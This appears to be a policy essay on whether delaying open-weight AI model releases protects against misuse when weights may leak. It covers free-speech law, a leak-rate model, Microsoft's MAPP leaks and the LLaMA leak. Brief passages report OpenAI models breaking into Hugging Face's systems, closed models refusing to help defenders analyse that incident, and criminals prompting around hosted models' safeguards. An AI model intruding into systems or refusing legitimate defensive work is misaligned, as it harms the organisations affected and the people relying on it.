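In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them there. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before removing the models, which helped the users copy them. A website that removes leaked weights should therefore give no advance notice.

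Newer software makes this kind of rescue easier. Noema Atlas, a peer-to-peer network for sharing models, can recirculate models that Hugging Face has removed, according to AI-Radar's *Noema Atlas*. By default, it also passes on any weights a user downloads from a public source.

The number of early downloads matters more than the number of websites. People downloaded the five malicious repositories 2,428 times before the researcher exposed them. If a leaked model were downloaded as many times, and one download in 100 left someone with a copy they were willing to share, about 24 people could put it back online.

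Removal still makes a model harder to get. On Hugging Face, a user can find a model by name, read other people's comments and load it with a line of code. Someone looking for a torrent has to know that it exists, find a working link and hope that enough people are still sharing the files. They also have to worry that the files contain malware. These obstacles may deter a careful company but probably won't stop a determined attacker.

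### Orders in advance and penalties afterwards

Hugging Face can remove any model without violating the First Amendment, which limits only the government. A free-speech question arises when a law forbids people from sharing weights or a judge orders someone to stop.

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or laws that forbid publication in advance. A prior restraint keeps material from the public while a court considers whether it may be published, whereas a person who faces a fine or a lawsuit afterwards can publish first and then argue in court that they had the right to.

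*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how hard it is for the US government to block publication in court. In 1971 the government tried to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It lost because it had not shown that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A judge asked to stop one person from sharing leaked weights would face the same problem if thousands of others were already sharing them.

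Courts treat licensing schemes less harshly than outright bans on publication. According to Mark and Scher, a scheme that restricts speech can survive if it sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, allows appeals to a court and makes the government justify each refusal. A law that made every developer wait 30 days would be more likely to pass these tests than one with no end date. Anthony Barrett's proposal to withhold weights until confidence in risk management is "sufficient" would need a more precise standard.

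### Three precedents for leaked weights

In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government for requiring an export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the version that people can read, because cryptographers use such code to exchange ideas. The court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, so the opinion is not binding, though other courts have adopted similar reasoning.

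The appeals court left open whether object code is protected, as Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court found it unprotected. The difference matters because weights are more like object code than source code.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host, Frederick Vopper, did not have to pay damages for broadcasting a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. The call was between two officials of a teachers' union during a pay dispute, and it was recorded in secret. The Court ruled for Vopper because he had played no part in the recording and had obtained the tape lawfully, and because the call was about a matter of public concern.

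A journalist who receives leaked weights and reports that the model helps people build weapons would have a strong defence under *Bartnicki*. Someone who reposts the whole file would have a weaker one, since the public can learn about the danger without getting the model. A person who downloads weights they know are stolen may also not have obtained them lawfully. The Supreme Court explicitly declined to decide whether its reasoning protects the disclosure of trade secrets.

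*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* concerned a trade secret that was already online. In October 1999, a program that could decrypt DVDs appeared on the internet. The industry group that controlled the encryption sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted the program, claiming that it revealed the group's trade secrets. The group won a court order against them in January 2000.

The California Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that free speech did not prevent such an order if the information was still secret. The next year, a lower court lifted the order because the program had spread so widely before January 2000 that little secrecy remained. The lower court added that an obscure or brief appearance online does not necessarily end a trade secret. A developer might therefore win an order against someone who reposts its weights within hours of a leak, while few people have them. It would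 probably lose if the weights had been popular on torrent sites for a few months.

Copyright law does not depend on secrecy. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court upheld an order against a website that offered the same DVD program, even though it accepted that the code was partly speech. The order relied on a law against tools that defeat copyright protection, and it barred the site from linking to the program as well as posting it. If Congress passed a law against sharing dangerous weights, a court could use similar reasoning to stop someone who posts only a torrent link.

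### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that weights are generally not speech because people do not use them to express ideas to one another. A programmer can read the source code of a small model and understand what it does, but even an expert cannot learn anything from a list of its weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, though they expect it to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss.

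The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed. In comments to the US government in 2024, it warned with Mozilla and others that courts might find First Amendment problems with export controls on published weights, and cited the cases on source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict open models. In a passage that NTIA quoted, the institute compared weights to object code, which communicates information to a computer, and concluded that people who want to publish weights have "a protected speech interest".

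The institute's comparison may weaken its case, because *Bernstein* protected code that communicates with people. A better argument is that scientists study weights to learn how models work, just as they study other data. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run models. That is true of most downloads, but a researcher who publishes a few layers of a leaked model to explain a dangerous fault would have a much stronger claim than someone who posts the whole file on 4chan.

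Rozenshtein also accepts some exceptions. A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it prevented them from using a model at all, just as a ban on a video game could violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The government could still win that case if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the message and it restricted no more speech than necessary.

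Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show a compelling reason for a law and to target it narrowly. Nobel and colleagues think the constitutional position is still unclear. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will protect models strongly, though they themselves expect weaker protection.

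Whether weights count as speech may not decide every case. Mark and Scher point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on software, whether or not they considered it speech, because the government was regulating what the software did. But a restriction also has to serve its purpose, which is easier to show before a leak. After a leak, the government must explain how punishing one more uploader would make anyone safer.

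### Whom would a ban on a leaked model reach?

A government could also forbid people to use a leaked model. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that nobody can meaningfully control weights once they are public. The journalist Tony Peng similarly predicts that American bans on open-weight models would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals can still get, such as guns and child sexual abuse material. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment, arguing that this would drive them underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

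LLaMA spread by torrent, and people ran it on laptops, so MacCarthy goes too far in writing that bad actors would need a platform like Hugging Face or an American cloud company. The argument is stronger for very large models such as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent the roughly 20 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, that the model would fill.

| Possible user | Would a US ban reach them? |
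|---|---|
| American company building a product on the model | Usually; customers, auditors or staff could report it |
| American model-sharing site | Yes, for copies it can recognise |
| Customer of an American cloud company | Sometimes; the cloud company may not know which model the customer runs |
| Hobbyist with a powerful computer at home | Rarely |
| Criminal group | Only if it needs an American service |
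| Foreign company | Only if it sells to Americans or uses their services |
| Foreign intelligence service | No |

Cloud companies might find a banned model by its checksum, but customers can encrypt their files. Confidential computing, which could help developers keep weights secret from outside testers, could also help customers hide leaked weights from cloud companies.

Reputable users are often cautious even without a special ban, as the Stanford team was when it held back Alpaca's weights. A company that knowingly builds a product on stolen weights also risks a trade-secret lawsuit, at least until the weights are widely known.

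A ban can greatly reduce the use of a leaked model without greatly reducing the harm it does. Suppose 10,000 groups use the model, and 100 of them want to attack computer systems. If a ban persuades 90 per cent of the ordinary users but only 10 per cent of the attackers to stop, the number of groups using the model falls by 89 per cent, to 1,080, but 90 of the 100 attackers remain. A ban would do more against harms that depend on many casual users, such as fake pornography, and against companies that hope to profit from a leak.

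MacCarthy recommends international cooperation, particularly with China, to deal with users beyond the reach of American law. He notes that the United States and China already work together against online scams and networks that share child sexual abuse material. To cooperate on a leaked American model, however, China would have to stop its own companies from using a rival's work for free. It would have little reason to agree unless it thought the model also endangered China.

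## How much protection does a delay give if the weights may leak?

A delay can be useful even if the weights leak before it ends. If a developer plans to wait 90 days and the weights leak on day 60, defenders have still had 60 days to prepare. The average number of days defenders get depends on how many people hold the weights, how likely each is to leak them, and how long the planned delay is. The model below is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often holders leak weights.

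### A simple model of leaks

Suppose N people hold the weights and each has the same small chance, h, of leaking them on any given day. The chance that one holder doesn't leak them that day is 1 − h, so the chance that nobody leaks them in T days is (1 − h)^(N × T). When h is small, this is almost exactly e^(−hNT), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of a leak within T days is almost exactly 1 − e^(−hNT).

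The average number of leak-free days is the chance that the weights are still private at each moment, added up over the whole wait, which equals (1 − exp(−hNT)) / (hN).

If h, the daily risk of a leak from each holder, is 1 in 10,000, then each holder's risk over 30 days is about 3 in 1,000. That is three times the risk that earlier examples used for a whole delay.

| Holders | Planned wait | Chance of a leak | Average leak-free days | Average days between leak and planned release |
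|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 days | 3 per cent | 29.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 90 days | 9 per cent | 86.1 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 30 days | 14 per cent | 27.9 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 90 days | 36 per cent | 72.5 | 17.5 |
| 200 | 30 days | 45 per cent | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 90 days | 83 per cent | 41.7 | 48.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 95 per cent | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 90 days | 99.99 per cent | 10.0 | 80.0 |

The last column shows the average time during which anyone can get the leaked weights while the developer is still waiting to release them. If the weights don't leak before the delay ends, that time counts as zero.

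Extending the wait from 30 to 90 days adds about 45 leak-free days on average with 50 holders, but only about half a day with 1,000. However long the wait, the average can't exceed 1/(hN) days, which is 200 days for 50 holders and 10 days for 1,000. A developer with 1,000 holders and a 30-day wait would gain about 18 leak-free days on average by cutting the number of holders to 50, compared with about half a day by waiting two months longer.

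The average is a good measure if every private day is equally useful, but some work is useful only when it is finished. Suppose a software company needs 20 days to write and distribute a patch. The chance that the weights stay private for that long is about 90 per cent with 50 holders and 14 per cent with 1,000.

### Is 1 in 10,000 a realistic rate?

LLaMA leaked after about seven days. Soon afterwards, a commenter on *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, wrote that thousands of people had access to the model, apparently because Meta's internal controls were weak. If 3,000 people held the weights for seven days, one leak suggests a rate of about 1 in 21,000 per holder per day. With only 1,000 holders, the rate would be about 1 in 7,000. These rates are probably too high, because they are based on a famous leak and leave out the models that did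 not leak.

Other kinds of secret have leaked much more slowly. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. It estimated the leak rate from three that became public: the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per day is about 3.6 per cent per year, roughly 150 times the highest of these. At Grimes's highest estimate, a secret with 1,000 holders would have only a 6 per cent chance of leaking in 90 days.

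Grimes's figures are probably too low for weights. Grimes deliberately favoured the conspirators, for example by counting all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who knew about PRISM. A whistleblower also usually has to persuade a journalist or an official, whereas someone who leaks weights can upload them anonymously to people eager to have them. On the other hand, Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which raises the estimates.

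Unlike the formula used here, Grimes's formula also limits the expected number of leaks to one per unit of time, so if the rate is per year, adding people to an already large group makes almost no difference.

### What the model leaves out

Uncertainty about the leak rate strengthens the case for a long wait. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 19 in 100,000, so that its average is still 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 holders, a 30-day wait then gives an average of 15.6 leak-free days, and a 90-day wait gives 32.3. The longer wait is worth much more than in the table because the holders may be trustworthy. If they aren't, the weights will probably leak in the first week or so under either plan. A month without a leak is also some evidence that the true rate is low.

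Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights. If 49 careful people each have a daily risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of a leak in 30 days is 1.5 per cent. Adding one person who keeps the weights on an unprotected server, with a daily risk of 1 in 100, raises it to 27 per cent. Finding and removing that person's copy would reduce the risk far more than removing ten of the others.

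The number of holders may also grow as the release date approaches, because hosting companies and other partners need copies for the launch. The developer then has to add up the risk day by day, a change Grimes (2016) made to the conspiracy model in *Correction*. With 20 holders for the first 25 days and 500 for the last five, the chance of a leak is 26 per cent, nearly twice that for 50 holders throughout. Yet the average number of leak-free days is 28.6, slightly more than in the table, because most leaks would come just before the release, when they do little damage. Llama 3.1, for example, leaked a day early.

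Holders' motives may also change during the delay. The leak model assumes that a holder is as likely to leak on day 29 as on day 1, a property that *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) calls "memoryless" in the conspiracy version of the model. In reality, someone who wants to make an AI model public has less reason to take a risk when the developer will publish it tomorrow, but may also feel that a leak on the last day does no harm.

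Penalties could lower h. Halving h for every holder has the same effect as halving the number of holders. With 1,000 holders, it would raise the average protection from a 30-day wait from 9.5 to 15.5 days. If accidents and break-ins made up half the risk, a penalty that prevented half the deliberate leaks would raise the average to only 11.9 days.

Holders do not always leak independently. An intruder who gets into a shared server can take the weights whether five or 50 employees use it, so the number of places that store a copy may matter more than the number of people. The leak model also counts only public leaks, so a spy could have the weights from the first day without shortening the leak-free time.

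### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

Since 2008 Microsoft has taken a similar risk with information about flaws in its software. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, it describes flaws to security companies shortly before it publishes the patches, so they can protect their customers sooner. The companies sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Wire China (2025) reported that the programme had around 100 partners, at least 19 of them Chinese. Most partners got 24 hours' notice, but a smaller group could get up to two weeks.

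Microsoft has confirmed one leak by a partner. In March 2012 someone published code for attacking a flaw in Windows, and Microsoft (2012) said the code appeared to match details given to partners. According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, which pointed to the partner programme as the source. In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced that Microsoft had removed a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaking its agreement. Customers who had installed the patch were already safe from the published attack.

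The evidence for later leaks is weaker. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), Microsoft suspected in 2021 that at least two other Chinese partners had leaked information about flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. Suspicion arose again in July 2025, when hackers began attacking SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the patch was due. According to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, Microsoft had notified partners three times between 24 June and 7 July, the day the attacks began.

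The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May, so other people had a reason to look for it. Microsoft said that there were "multiple working theories". ProPublica reported that hackers also found a way around the first patch. They might therefore have breached some of the more than 400 victim organisations even if nobody had leaked anything.

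These cases allow a rough estimate of a leak rate. Microsoft publishes patches monthly, so the programme had gone through about 200 rounds by mid-2025. With 100 partners and one day's notice each time, that makes 20,000 partner-days. One leak gives a rate of 1 in 20,000 per partner per day, and three give about 1 in 6,700. The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 lies between them, partly by luck. The estimate is per company, not per person, and it ignores undetected leaks and the longer notice some partners had.

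Microsoft kept the programme after these incidents but gave less information to the partners it considered riskier. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. In August 2025, Microsoft said that partners subject to such laws would receive only a written description of each flaw, at the same time as the patch. It now gives these partners six hours' notice before the patch, still without sample attack code. Other partners get 24 hours, and experienced ones can get five days.

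A developer could limit early copies of weights in the same way. Sending them to 500 people at launch partners one day before release, instead of 30 days before, would cut the exposure from 15,000 holder-days to 500. The comparison with Microsoft is imperfect, because information about a flaw loses most of its value once customers install the patch, while leaked weights keep working.

### The sceptic's argument

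A sceptic could argue that a delay is worse than useless:

1. The weights will leak before the delay ends.
2. A leaked copy gives attackers everything that publication would.
3. A delay therefore keeps the model only from people who obey the law.

The first premise is too strong. OpenAI released GPT-4 as a hosted model in March 2023, and its weights are not known to have leaked in the more than three and a half years since. If 50 people had held the weights throughout, each with a 1 in 10,000 daily risk of leaking them, the chance of no leak would be about 0.1 per cent. OpenAI must have had fewer holders or a much lower daily risk per person. Anthropic and Google have also run hosted models for years without a known leak of their main models' weights.

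The sceptic can reply that these companies never meant to publish those weights and guard them as their most valuable property. A developer that will give its model away next month has less reason to spend money on security, and its staff may see little wrong in giving it away early. These are good reasons to expect more frequent leaks during a delay, but not a leak every time. As far as anyone knows, no weights leaked during Moonshot's 11-day delay. The premise that a delayed model will leak is much more plausible when a developer hands out hundreds of copies, as Meta did.

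A sceptic can also object that the record of closed models is poor evidence about espionage. But even if an intelligence service has stolen a model's weights, most criminals do not have its copy, so a delay may still protect people from them.

One objection to the second premise is that a leaked copy may be hard to run. The largest LLaMA model ran on one rented chip, but Kimi K3 needs about 20. Needing that many chips would not stop a criminal group with some money. A LLaMA user reported paying $1.50 per chip per hour in 2023. At that rate, 20 chips would cost $30 an hour, or about $22,000 for a month of continuous use. An attacker who needed the model for one afternoon would pay far less.

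A leaked copy may also be worse than the finished product. But miqu was among the best downloadable models of its time, despite being old and quantised. And an unfinished model might have weaker safeguards, which an attacker would see as an advantage.

Even if both premises were true, a delay would still give protection until the weights leaked. With 1,000 holders and a 95 per cent chance of a leak, the 30-day delay in the table gives an average of 9.5 leak-free days. If attackers had obtained the weights of Claude Mythos Preview ten days after its announcement, Mozilla would have lost only part of its head start in patching Firefox.

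Such a head start may matter more as attacks become faster. Schappert (2026) wrote in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that Mythos had cut the time defenders have for patching from days to a few hours. Schappert also described a security briefing that more than 250 experts helped shape. According to the briefing, the main difficulty was no longer finding flaws, but deciding which ones mattered and fixing them in time. A delay therefore does little for an organisation that lacks the staff to install patches.

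### Defenders without the model

The sceptic's best reply is that after a leak, attackers can use the model while a hospital or bank that respects the developer's rights has to wait for the official release. The last column of the table shows how long this period lasts. With 1,000 holders, extending the delay from 30 to 90 days adds half a day without a leak and almost 60 days in which only people willing to use leaked weights have them.

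An incident in July 2026 suggests why defenders' access to model weights could matter. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack. According to ComplexDiscovery, the leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. With its own copy of a capable model, Hugging Face could do the work without being blocked by another company's filters.

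Publishing weights may not always help defenders more than attackers. Amodei rejected the general claim that it does in July 2026, though he agreed that open weights give customers more control. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that works, but defenders have to patch every machine that has it. The defenders in the Hugging Face case also needed only a capable model that would answer them, so a hosted model that refused verified defenders less often could have been enough.

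A developer can offer defenders hosted access from the first day of a delay and widen it as soon as a leak is confirmed. After a leak, it could also publish the official weights early, since attackers already have them. But a rule that automatically ended the delay after a leak would reward a developer for staging one. It would be safer to let a regulator decide whether to end the delay, and to give defenders hosted access in the meantime. Hosted access would not help an organisation that cannot send its data to another company, so some of the imbalance between attackers and defenders would remain.

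### Did the LLaMA leak do the harm that people predicted?

The leak of LLaMA in March 2023 led many experts to expect a wave of scams and disinformation. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, reproduces a letter in which the two senators warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Apart from answers LLaMA would give when asked, they cited only mild misuse, in which people had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

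AI as Normal Technology questioned the risk of malicious use from the start. It pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, with no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. Lies were already easy to write, and the hard part was getting people to believe them. The newsletter said people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months.

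A reader objected that malicious users try to hide, so the absence of reports might mean little. The newsletter replied that software could detect large quantities of machine-written text reasonably well. This is a fair answer for mass disinformation, but not for a criminal who uses a model at home to write a few lines of malicious code.

The best evidence from that period is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of 212 AI tools that people sold or shared for criminal purposes between February and September 2023. The tools used OpenAI's hosted models most often. Only two reportedly used a model built on the original LLaMA, a role-playing model called Pygmalion-13B. Another used an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released officially. Criminals could evidently get what they wanted from hosted models, often by writing prompts that got around the safeguards.

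The tools were not very good, either. Lin and colleagues asked nine of them for programs to exploit two specific flaws in call-centre software. Of the 50 programs the tools produced, 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 participants recognised 78 per cent of the AI-written phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of ordinary phishing emails. But the study could not count people who ran LLaMA privately, and models have improved greatly since 2023.

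There is more evidence of sexual misuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* describes an allegation that people used LLaMA for chatbots that acted out rape and abuse, including one called "Allie". Lore, the founder of the chatbot site Chub, told Fortune that the open release of Llama had started something like a gold rush. The site's most popular scenarios involved written child sexual abuse. Early warnings focused more on scams and disinformation than on these uses. It is unclear how much of the growth in sexual misuse came from the leaked model and how much from later official releases.

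Meta published Llama 2 about four and a half months after the first LLaMA leaked, which makes it hard to attribute any later harm to the leak. For example, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT, but it used Llama 2, so the researchers did not need the leaked weights.

Early reviews of open models in general reached similar conclusions. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) described the evidence that open models added to existing risks as "quite limited". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) found too little research to measure the added risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no existing model gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they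 could find online, but that future models might.

This evidence does not show the predicted surge in fraud and malware from LLaMA, so delaying that model longer would probably have prevented little of either. LLaMA was roughly as capable as GPT-3, which people had been using for years, so its leak is a poor guide to the leak of a model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise warned against treating the absence of a catastrophe with open-weight models as proof that they are safe.

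### When a rival publishes a comparable model

A delay also loses much of its value once somebody else publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities. This can happen even if everyone who holds the delayed model's weights keeps them secret.

The research group Epoch AI estimates how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. An October 2026 entry in its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model. For capabilities overall, Epoch AI estimates that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate.

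Suppose that a developer has the strongest model in the world and that a rival will publish an equal one in 120 days. A 30-day wait would end before then, so the rival's release would not reduce its protection. With 50 holders of the weights, a one-year wait would give an average of 168 days without a leak, but only 90 of them would come before the rival's release. The remaining days would give no protection from the model's abilities, because anyone could already download an equally capable model.

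Most developers of open-weight models are not that far ahead, and they compete most closely with one another. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. If a rival publishes after 21 days, the average protection from a 30-day wait when 50 parties hold the weights falls from 27.9 days to 19.9.

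A developer that waits may also lose customers to a rival that does not. A law could let developers stop waiting once a comparable model is public, much as the 2025 export control exempted closed models weaker than the best published one. But a regulator would have to compare the models on the abilities that caused the concern. A rival's model might match a delayed one on general tests but be months behind at breaking into computers, so the delay would still protect people from those attacks.

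Who can use a model during the delay can affect how soon a rival catches up. Competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, as Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing with Fable. A developer that allows public use during the delay may therefore shorten the time before a substitute appears, even if the weights stay private. Limiting early access to testers and defenders would reduce this risk, but it would also reveal less about how ordinary people use the model.
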